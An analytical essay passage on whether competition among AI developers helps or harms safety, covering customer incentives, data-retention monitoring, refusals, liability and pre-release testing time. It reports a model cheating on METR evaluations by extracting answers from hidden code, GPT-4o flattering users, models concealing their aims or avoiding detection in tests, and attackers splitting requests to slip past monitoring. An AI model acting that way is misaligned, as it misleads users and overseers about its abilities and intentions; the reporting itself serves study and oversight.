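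A government could even add a developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can make the race safer in some circumstances, partly because private companies respond by becoming more careful. In the contest where a disaster only cancels the prize, the companies would speed up instead. If a public developer joined two companies and kept its speed at 10%, the companies would speed up slightly, from 33% to 36%. The overall chance of disaster would stay at about 33% because the public developer would sometimes win. Adding a third ordinary company instead would raise that chance to 40%.

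## Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Most models of companies racing to develop AI leave out what customers want, yet customers lose money when an AI system makes mistakes. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to write 100,000 letters a year, 1% of the letters contain an error, and each error costs $50 to correct. The errors cost the insurer $50,000 a year. If another seller's system makes half as many, the insurer can pay up to $25,000 a year more for it without losing money. A developer that reduces errors can therefore charge more or take customers from its rivals, so competition should push all developers towards safer systems.

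Customers will pay for a safer model only if they bear the harm themselves and can tell which model is safer. Harms from AI differ a good deal on both counts.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | What the buyer can find out before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | The buyer, and people who rely on its work | A good deal, by trying the model on its own tasks |
| Leaked data | The buyer, and the people the data describe | The contract terms, but not how good the seller's security is |
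| Flattery | The user, often much later | Little, because it feels like good service |
| Help to a criminal | The criminal's victims | Little, and the buyer has no reason to look |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Possibly everyone | Almost nothing |

In the last case the seller may not know much either. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their aims, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

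Even buyers who bear all of the harm may not pay enough for safety if they can't tell which models are safe. Say a bank would pay $50 more for a model that never leaks data, but can't tell the secure models from the others. If half of the models on sale are secure, the bank will pay at most $25 extra for one picked at random. A developer that spends $30 per customer on security then loses money on it, so careful developers stop spending it. Buyers can learn from experience which models give wrong answers, because those turn up every week, but they learn much less that way about a leak that happens once in ten years.

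### Client firms that compete on safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much profit-seeking companies would spend on making a model safer. One provider sells its model to several client firms that compete with each other. They might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. In the main version of the model, accidents cost the provider nothing directly. It cares about safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model. Events happen in this order:

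1. The provider collects safety data, such as examples of advice the model should refuse to give, and trains the model on them.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over its fee.
3. Each client may add safety data of its own, which makes only its own version safer.
4. The clients compete for customers.

Accidents cost a client *b*/*n*^β for each unit it sells, where *n* is the amount of safety data, *b* is the cost with the least possible data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces the cost. If *b* is 100 and β is 0.5, the cost falls to 10 with 100 examples, 5 with 400, and 2.5 with 1,600. Each halving takes four times as much data, so at some point the next example costs more than it saves. The provider's examples are also less relevant to a client's work than the client's own. With one set of parameter values, 10,000 of the provider's examples reduce the cost as much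 as 100 of the client's.

Competing clients end up with more safety data than would be best for their joint profits. A travel agency that reduces its accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. The agency gains from those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. With five clients whose products are fairly similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 0.5, the formulas give each client 76% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profit. The extra data isn't necessarily wasteful, because the best level in this example is slightly higher still once the benefit to the clients' own customers is included.

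More competition doesn't always increase safety, though. If the number of clients in the example rises from two to five, each client's target for safety data falls by about 22%, because each client sells less and so has fewer accidents to prevent.

#### Why the provider may spend too little

Suppose that $1 million of safety work by the provider would save each of ten clients $150,000, or $1.5 million in all. The work is worth doing, but the provider has to pay for it before it negotiates fees. If its bargaining power equals the clients', it recovers only half of the saving, $750,000, so it doesn't do the work. The clients together would pay more to have it done, but each bargains alone.

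The provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for everyone's profits if bargaining power is equal, subscription fees are flat, and provider data lose relevance as in the example above. Charging by the token, as Anthropic mostly does, further weakens the provider's incentive to collect data. A fee per token raises the client's cost of each sale, so the client loses more money from the fee than the provider earns from it.

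Clients in the model add to the provider's data until they reach their own safety target. A provider that contributes less therefore doesn't necessarily make the final product less safe, but its clients have to add more data and pay more for the same result. Final safety exceeds the clients' target only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds it or a regulator sets a higher minimum.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk and considers frequent, fairly small errors that more training predictably reduces. The calculations also assume that clients are similar and that none can drive the others out of business. The main model has only one developer, which is a bigger limitation when asking whether rival developers make each other safer. Tsoy sketches a version with several developers, in which a rival's offer lets clients bargain for lower fees but leaves safety spending unchanged.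 However, that sketch assigns clients to developers in advance, perhaps at random, so a developer can't win clients by being safer. The theory gives good reason to think that travel agencies will compete to have the safer chatbot, but it is very little help in predicting whether competition will make Anthropic and OpenAI safer.

### Harms that the buyer doesn't pay for

Tsoy's clients care about accidents that cost them money, through lost reputation or fines. Bengio and colleagues write that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread over many people, appear late or are hard to trace to their source. Their example is a system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, while the person paying for the service gets what they asked for.

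They also expect competition to put developers that spend heavily on reducing such risks at a disadvantage. This is compatible with Tsoy's argument because the two claims concern different rows of the table. A company can compete hard to reduce wrong answers while neglecting biological misuse.

Companies' disclosures have a similar bias. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little on the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. A prospectus is meant to warn potential shareholders, so this focus is roughly what the law requires. The people with the most reason to read about harms to the public must therefore look elsewhere.

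### When users like the harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version praised users' bad ideas and agreed with nearly everything they wrote. OpenAI later said that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the update before release had liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

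Customers' taste for flattery helped cause the problem before the release, and public complaints afterwards quickly led to a reversal. But this flattery was so crude that people laughed at it, and a milder form might well have stayed. Three days is also too short to tell whether OpenAI was losing customers or was simply embarrassed.

Milder safety problems are hard to detect from the scores that buyers compare. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

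Anthropic told investors in a filing that people who enjoy Claude at home go on to recommend it at work, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. If an agreeable model wins more of those recommendations, flattery could increase sales to businesses too, even if businesses, which want correct answers, are harder to flatter than private users. In the same filing, Anthropic concedes that nobody yet fully understands how regular use affects mental health.

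### Thirty days of stored prompts

A skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into requests that each look harmless. To catch such patterns, Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would keep all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Many business customers were used to zero data retention, under which the seller stores nothing after answering. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data. It also says that it logs each time a reviewer sees the data, and that it deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

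Despite these assurances, banks, healthcare providers and law firms found that they couldn't use the models without breaking privacy rules, and Microsoft restricted use by its own staff, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors didn't follow, and OpenAI announced zero retention for its own models in August, as Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports.

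Anthropic also discussed the issue on page 49 of its share prospectus, according to Mowshowitz, who counts it among the causes of the weak third quarter. It is unclear how many sales Anthropic lost because of the issue, since it was also hearing complaints about prices and safeguards.

On 1 September Anthropic promised a replacement, which it began introducing on 23 November. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but they can store them with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans this data from time to time for signs of a serious attack. If it finds any, the customer receives the details and decides what to do, and Anthropic receives an alert without the underlying data.

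This protects outsiders less well in at least one respect. If the attacker is the customer or works for the customer, the alert warns the people it should catch. An attack spread over several companies' accounts may also be harder to see when each company holds its own records, though Anthropic could perhaps compare the alerts. But the new system removes the danger of thieves targeting a central store of confidential documents from banks and law firms.

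Customers pushed Anthropic towards a version of monitoring that they could accept, so competition changed the safeguard without destroying it. Anthropic could have dropped it, and Engadget reports that the company did decide against such a rule for its latest Opus model. But it designed a replacement with more than 100 customers, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic won't charge for it. Customers had no reason to care whether the new version catches as many attackers as the old one, and neither Metz nor Engadget mentions Anthropic publishing a comparison.

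### Refusals and the cost of screening

Customers also notice when a safeguard blocks harmless work. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them from attackers, and its classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 10,000 harmless requests along with the 95 dangerous ones. Nearly all the complaints will be about the harmless requests, and a developer that blocks fewer of these will please its customers.

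A developer can reduce refusals by making its classifier more accurate or more lenient, and customers see fewer refusals either way. With Fable 5.2, customers could tell from experience that fewer requests were blocked, but they had to take Anthropic's word that the protection was as strong as before. Competition rewards the reduction in refusals because customers can check it.

Developers can also reduce the harm to customers when a request is wrongly flagged. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5, but keeps prompts 30 days*, Fable 5's fallback to the weaker Opus 4.8 also covered biology and chemistry, so a biologist whose innocent question was flagged got a poorer answer instead of none. This is probably the most favourable case for competition, because customers lose less and dangerous requests still don't reach the stronger model.

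Screening loses developers goodwill and also costs them money. Bengio and colleagues rate filters as very effective against misuse and accidental harm, but note that filters need extra computing. If screening took 1% of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, it would cost nearly $100 million that quarter, largely to protect people who aren't customers. A developer under pressure to cut prices could save part of this sum by screening less, without delaying any release, and its customers would be unlikely to notice.

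### Does a reputation for safety win business?

Amodei's argument that businesses will pay for models they can control is hard to test. Anthropic has won many business customers, but its models' coding ability could by itself explain much of that. A test would need to compare what businesses pay for models that differ only in safety.

The retention dispute both supports and weakens his argument. Banks, hospitals and law firms do care about control, and they are the customers one would expect a careful developer to attract. But they wanted control over their own data, and they turned down a model because of a measure that would have protected other people.

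Anthropic lost a much larger customer, the federal government, in a dispute over its limits on how its models may be used. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Nolan explains that the company had refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the dispute could make other customers hesitate. This suggests that the company doesn't count on the refusal to bring in business, though some customers may have admired it and bought more.

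Anthropic also claims that good practice spreads, because rivals copy whatever earns trust. Amodei calls this a race to the top. The best evidence for it is the spread of written safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will test for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. These frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what they commit a company to do. Governments have also begun to require some of the same practices, so rivals may have been responding to governments as much as to Anthropic. There is little evidence so far on how well voluntary measures work over time.

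The opposite happened with data retention. OpenAI kept zero retention and used the difference to its advantage. Metz reports that it is testing a service that would go further by hiding customers' prompts from OpenAI even while its computers process them. This would appeal to a law firm, but it would also make misuse harder to detect unless OpenAI can build automatic checks into it. Practices seem to spread easily when customers like them, which is some reason to expect encrypted storage that customers control to spread faster than monitoring did.

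### Making someone pay for the rest

Liability can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, but courts would first have to decide who is responsible. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may struggle to connect a harm to a particular design choice, and that the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that used it and the individual user may all have contributed. Agents that act with little supervision make responsibility even harder to establish.

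Tsoy finds that the split of liability between a provider and its clients hardly matters. If a law moves part of the existing liability from a client, such as a travel agency, to the provider, the provider raises its fee by the same amount and safety spending stays the same. This assumes that the two can bargain freely and know the risks. New liability, for harm that neither of them paid for before, usually leads to more safety work. But if more training can't prevent the accidents, the added liability mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce safety spending.

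Very large harms are different because no company can pay for them. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $500 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $200 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be only $200 million a year, and outsiders would bear the other $300 million. The developer's market value before the disaster is a poor measure of what it could pay, since much of that value depends on future sales that the disaster would probably destroy.

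Insurance could help if the insurer could pay more than the company can and charged careful companies less. The first condition may not hold. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. In the example, a policy that covered $10 billion would cost about $10 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm, before the insurer's own expenses. Such a policy would have little effect on a developer that could already pay $200 billion. It would matter more for a small client firm with $100 million in assets, which otherwise has almost nothing to lose from a large accident.

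The second condition is also difficult to meet, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the millions of past accidents they use to set car premiums. If they can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, they will charge both the same, and an insured company will then have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one. An insurer could reduce this problem by requiring tests before covering a model. Even if the policy paid at most $10 billion, the insurer would want to find any flaw that might cost it that much, including some that could do far greater damage.

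## How release intervals and testing time have changed

After GPT-4, OpenAI took fourteen months to release its next leading model. In 2026 it released one about every eight weeks. A company can release often and still test each model for a long time, so the shorter intervals do not prove that developers test less than they used to, though critics often treat them as proof. A company that finishes a model every month and tests each one for five months has five models in testing at once and still releases one every month.

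The release interval, the time between one model's release and the next, is a poor guide to how long a model is tested. The pre-release period, from the end of a model's training to its release, affects safety much more directly because it limits how long anyone can study the finished model. Outside access is the time that testers from other organisations have with a model before its release. It is usually shorter than the pre-release period, but outsiders can find out more about it because developers and testers sometimes publish the dates.

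### OpenAI's releases since GPT-4

The table lists models that OpenAI launched as its strongest overall or its strongest for reasoning or coding. It leaves out cheaper models and improved versions. Including GPT-4 Turbo, an improved GPT-4 from November 2023, would split the longest gap in two.

| Model | General release | Days since the model above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 |
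| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 122 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 168 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 48 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

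The average gap between GPT releases was 175 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 52 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Since then it has been 69 days, but that average covers only three gaps, which is too few to show a trend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that safety requirements the company introduced after an incident in July 2026 slow its releases. Those requirements could explain the 75 days before GPT-6.2, during which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. They can't explain most of the 77 days before GPT-5.6, because most of those days passed before the requirements existed.

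In June 2026 Daily Sabah wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models "roughly every four to six weeks", without giving a count. Leading models generally came out more slowly than that. OpenAI's three most recent gaps at the time were eight, four and seven weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 in April and Fable 5 in June, an average gap of at least nine weeks.

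If every model counts, an interval of four to six weeks is probably too long. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* dates the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to 28 September and 7 October, so three models came out in 15 days. NDTV counted at least 10 to 12 launches and updates by five US developers in September, or one per developer about every two weeks. The same article cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten Chinese companies that month. People can therefore argue that the industry is racing, or that it isn't, by choosing whether to count variants.

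### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

The best-known claim about testing time is from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 had been tested for six months but testers had only days with o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). They said testers had found some worrying abilities in GPT-4 only after two months. The sources blamed competition for the change, which one person testing o3 called "reckless".

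They also complained about OpenAI's tests of whether someone could make a model more dangerous by training it further, for instance on material about biological weapons. OpenAI had committed to running these tests, which need special data and outside experts, but the Financial Times reported that it had run them only on older, less capable models.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient, and that the intermediate versions it gave testers were nearly identical to the final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's written safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did not dispute the number of days in any of these replies.

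The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the effect of competition. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, when it had few customers to lose and no close rival. Testers also had more to discover about GPT-4 because nobody had used a model like it, whereas by the time o3 was released in April 2025 they had studied its predecessor, o1.

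The newspaper's eight sources may also have had different experiences. Some described less than a week of testing, while OpenAI's safety report on o3 mentions one outside test that lasted 15 days. Both can be true if OpenAI gave some testers the model earlier than others.

### How long outside testers get

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the periods that developers and testers have published. An AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the research, and the blogger checked only some of it, so single entries may be wrong. Many developers also publish no dates at all.

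| Model | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Invited experts | About ten weeks, inferred from the dates |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 (April 2025) | Not stated | 15 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI | Several weeks |
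| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Outside testers already had only about a week of access in September 2024, seven months before the Financial Times article. That time hasn't clearly fallen since, although OpenAI's release interval became much shorter after GPT-5. This is some evidence against a simple link between release intervals and testing time, but a week may also just be close to the least a tester will accept.

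Under the European Union's code of practice for general AI models, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. Of the models in the table, only GPT-4o and possibly GPT-5 had that much testing time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise found that testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch, although the government institutes in the US and UK sometimes get deeper access than other testers.

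*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes the benefits and drawbacks of giving external testers more time. In a short period, testers can try basic prompts and find obvious weaknesses. A longer period allows more expert work, but the developer has to spare staff to supervise it and may have to delay the release. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that testers end up evaluating a version the company never sells.

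Some tests take hours, while others take more than a week. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their users or developers, got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the release. It concluded that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this and released the model without one from Apollo.

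#### What more days wouldn't solve

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, suggests that time is no longer the main obstacle for some questions. METR (2026) received the final version of the model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden code:

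| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures reliable. It judged that the model did not pose one particular danger, fully automated AI research, partly because other scores OpenAI had shared looked unremarkable. It also warned that if later models misbehaved less in tests, they might merely have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that testing before release can't rule this out, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

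METR's independence from OpenAI was also limited. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had also relied on statements by OpenAI that it couldn't verify, including that training hadn't put direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning.

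On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms for Apollo, which will have six people there for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

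Four months is far longer than any period in the table, and the work isn't tied to one launch. But at its recent pace, OpenAI would release one or two leading models before the team finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the company hasn't delivered it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

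### Safety reports that came late or not at all

Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. In the card, Google deferred the detailed technical report until the 2.5 models were generally available, though people were already using the preview. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager".

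British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in 2024. Google and other companies had agreed there to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outsiders such as government institutes had taken part in testing, according to Fortune (2025). Because Google's report was late, nobody outside the company could check what it had done for three weeks, while customers were deciding whether to use the model. The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

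xAI, now SpaceXAI, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card the following month. In December of that year DeepSeek released version 3.2 of its model with open weights, and its system card didn't mention any safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* allows that the company may have run tests and kept the results to itself. The newsletter thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but objected that a developer should find that out before publishing weights it can't recall.

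The practice seems to have improved at the companies that already published the most. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a dated list of its evaluations. METR's report on GPT-4o came out twelve weeks after the model, whereas its reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out on the day of release. But the list includes no Google models and only two reports on individual models for 2026, compared with six in 2025 that METR produced with a developer. The number may have fallen partly because METR has moved on to assessing developers' overall risks.

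A California law signed in September 2025 requires developers to disclose safety information but doesn't require them to test their systems.

### Did rivals' launches move the dates?

When a company launches a system soon after a rival does, it may be responding to the rival or following a plan made months earlier. Outsiders can easily confuse these cases because companies seldom publish their plans.

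Goldman (2025) recalls that Google declared a "code red" after the release of ChatGPT, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten the future of search. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 without offering it to the general public, so ChatGPT very probably led Google to offer a chatbot sooner than it otherwise would have. How much sooner is a guess, because Google had never announced a release date.

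DeepSeek's release of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 changed the launch date of OpenAI's o3-mini little, if at all. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced on 17 January that o3-mini would ship in about two weeks, and it launched on 31 January. A week after R1's release, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Other launches may have moved, but he didn't say which.

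Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in a memo on 1 December 2025, after Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. A press report reposted in Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it forward because of competitors. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025) reports that some employees wanted to postpone the launch to develop the model further.

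OpenAI gave a different account. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its date. OpenAI executives said selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, points out that OpenAI must then have completed it before the memo. The unnamed sources could still be right, because OpenAI could have finished the model in November, planned to launch it just before Christmas and then launched it on 11 December. If they are right, the launch moved by three weeks at most. Neither account mentions a safety test that OpenAI shortened or dropped, and the employees who wanted a delay reportedly wanted a better product.

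#### What clusters of launches show

If launches provoke launches, release dates should bunch together. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, a preliminary paper that no journal has reviewed, derives this from a model of two companies. Each product gets better and safer the longer its maker works on it, but at a slowing rate, so that after *t* years its quality is 1 − e^(−γ*t*). The company that releases first gets a share α of the market. With a discount rate of *r*, a company without a rival releases at

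*t* = (1/γ) ln((γ + *r*)/*r*).

In Qi's equations, if γ is 1 and *r* is 0.1, release comes after 2.4 years when there is no rival. With a rival and a fairly small first-mover advantage (α = 55%), it comes after about 1.05 years, which cuts development time by more than half.

Qi concludes that both companies release at this early date. But under the paper's assumptions, if one company releases after 1.05 years, its rival earns about 10% more by waiting until 2.4 years and selling a better product to 45% of the market than by releasing at the same time and taking half the market. The theory is therefore much better at explaining why one company hurries than why two launch together.

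Companies sometimes launch models on the same day, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February 2026. This doesn't show that either company hurried. The dates could match by chance, since two companies that each picked seven working days a year at random would share at least one in about 18% of years. Or one company may have had a finished model waiting and chosen that day to share the attention the other's launch would get.

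Release dates also change for reasons other than competition. The reporter who revealed the December plan wrote that OpenAI's dates often shift because of development problems or a shortage of servers, according to Techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*.

### Other reasons for shorter testing

Developers could reasonably spend less time testing each model if each differed less from the one before. On Epoch AI's index, the three OpenAI releases that followed GPT-5.2 gained only 1.2, 2.0 and 3.4 points. METR used this reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and treated the model as a small step along a known trend. Allowing a wide margin, it projected that time horizons would reach at most about 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even a model at that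 level would be unlikely to pose the dangers it was studying. As long as new models stay below that level, testers only have to confirm that they are on trend.

The method depends on the measurement staying reliable, but by June 2026, whether GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the limit depended on how METR treated cheating. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could also pass a dangerous level through steps that each looked small. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times GPT-5's estimate from less than eleven months earlier.

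Total testing time may not have fallen as much as the time per model. A developer that releases one model a year and gives outsiders ten weeks to test it allows 70 days of testing, and so does a developer that releases seven models a year and allows ten days for each. The two schedules may be about equally good for finding known weaknesses. But a tester who needs three weeks to build an experiment can't use any of the ten-day periods, unless the developer also provides access between releases.

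Automation likewise helps mainly with tests that already exist. Once testers have written a set of tasks, they can run it on the next model quickly and cheaply, but anything new still requires people. METR's software can run a model through all of METR's tasks, but staff have to decide which successes involved cheating. Automation therefore supports OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times for repeated tests, but it does little to explain how testers could find an unexpected ability in days when one of GPT-4's took two months to find.

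Finally, testing can start before training ends. Developers save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and testers can begin with those. OpenAI now says it evaluates models and safeguards throughout. It also says a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. If so, OpenAI has studied a model for longer than the pre-release period suggests. Early testing also lets the company fix a fault during training, when that is easiest.

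Later training can change a model after an earlier version has been tested. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test one version and release another. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 in February 2025, but to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Outside access has improved in this respect, at least for METR's testing of OpenAI's models.

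### Records that would settle the question

Developers already have most of the data. For each model, an outsider would need to know when training ended, when employees began using the model, when each tester received the final version, and when the company received the results. It would also help to know which tests the company had planned, which it dropped, and what it changed because of a finding.

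The most useful record would be each model's planned release date as it stood two months before launch. Researchers could then compare models launched after a competitor's release in those two months with models that had no such competition. If competition cuts testing, the first group should more often have launched ahead of plan, and testers should have had less time with the final version than the company intended. If release dates moved earlier but testing time wasn't cut, the companies gave up something else, such as polish or spare servers.

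Even that comparison would measure time rather than safety. Connecting the two would require checking whether another two or four weeks of testing would have found the serious faults that came to light after release. Companies could do this for their own past releases. If the UK institute can find a fault in an afternoon, that suggests nobody ran the relevant test, whereas faults that take two months of use to appear are the kind missed when the pre-release period is shorter.

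## How much developers spend on safety

Testing a model takes people and computing power as well as time. A developer that halves the testing period before a release could still examine its model thoroughly by doubling the number of testers, while one that keeps to its schedule could cut its testing team without announcing it. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without knowing what developers spend on safety, and no developer seems to have published an audited figure.

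### What to count

Safety spending is the staff, money and computing that a developer uses for safety testing, safeguards, protection against theft and alignment research. Some of this work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also brings in customers. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon does little for sales. Protection against theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals and also protects the developer's trade secrets.

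The total therefore depends on which of these activities one includes. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are for an invented developer that is growing fast.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to follow instructions | 300 | 1,200 |
| Protecting the model from theft | 100 | 250 |
| Screening requests for misuse | 60 | 150 |
| Testing for weapons risks, and alignment research | 40 | 80 |
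| Everything the company spends | 5,000 | 14,000 |

The company can truthfully say that its safety spending more than tripled, from $500 million to $1,680 million, and rose from 10% to 12% of its budget. A critic who counts only weapons tests and alignment research as safety can also truthfully say that safety's share of the budget fell from 0.8% to about 0.6%, although the company spent twice as much on that work.

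Whether total safety spending or its share of the budget matters more depends on the work. Testing one model for weapons risks takes about the same number of biologists whether the developer has a thousand salespeople or three thousand. But people who check every change to a training method have more to check when the company hires more engineers, so their team can double in size and still fall behind.

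The critic's narrow count is more useful for judging the effect of competition. Competition already pushes developers to make their models follow instructions, so spending a lot on that isn't evidence that they would protect outsiders at their own expense.

Financial accounts also leave out the sales a developer gives up for safety. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion for the first nine months. If Anthropic had shut these customers out in January, it would have lost that revenue without recording any of it as safety spending. But only part of the loss would have been a cost of safety, because some of these customers were probably rivals copying its models.

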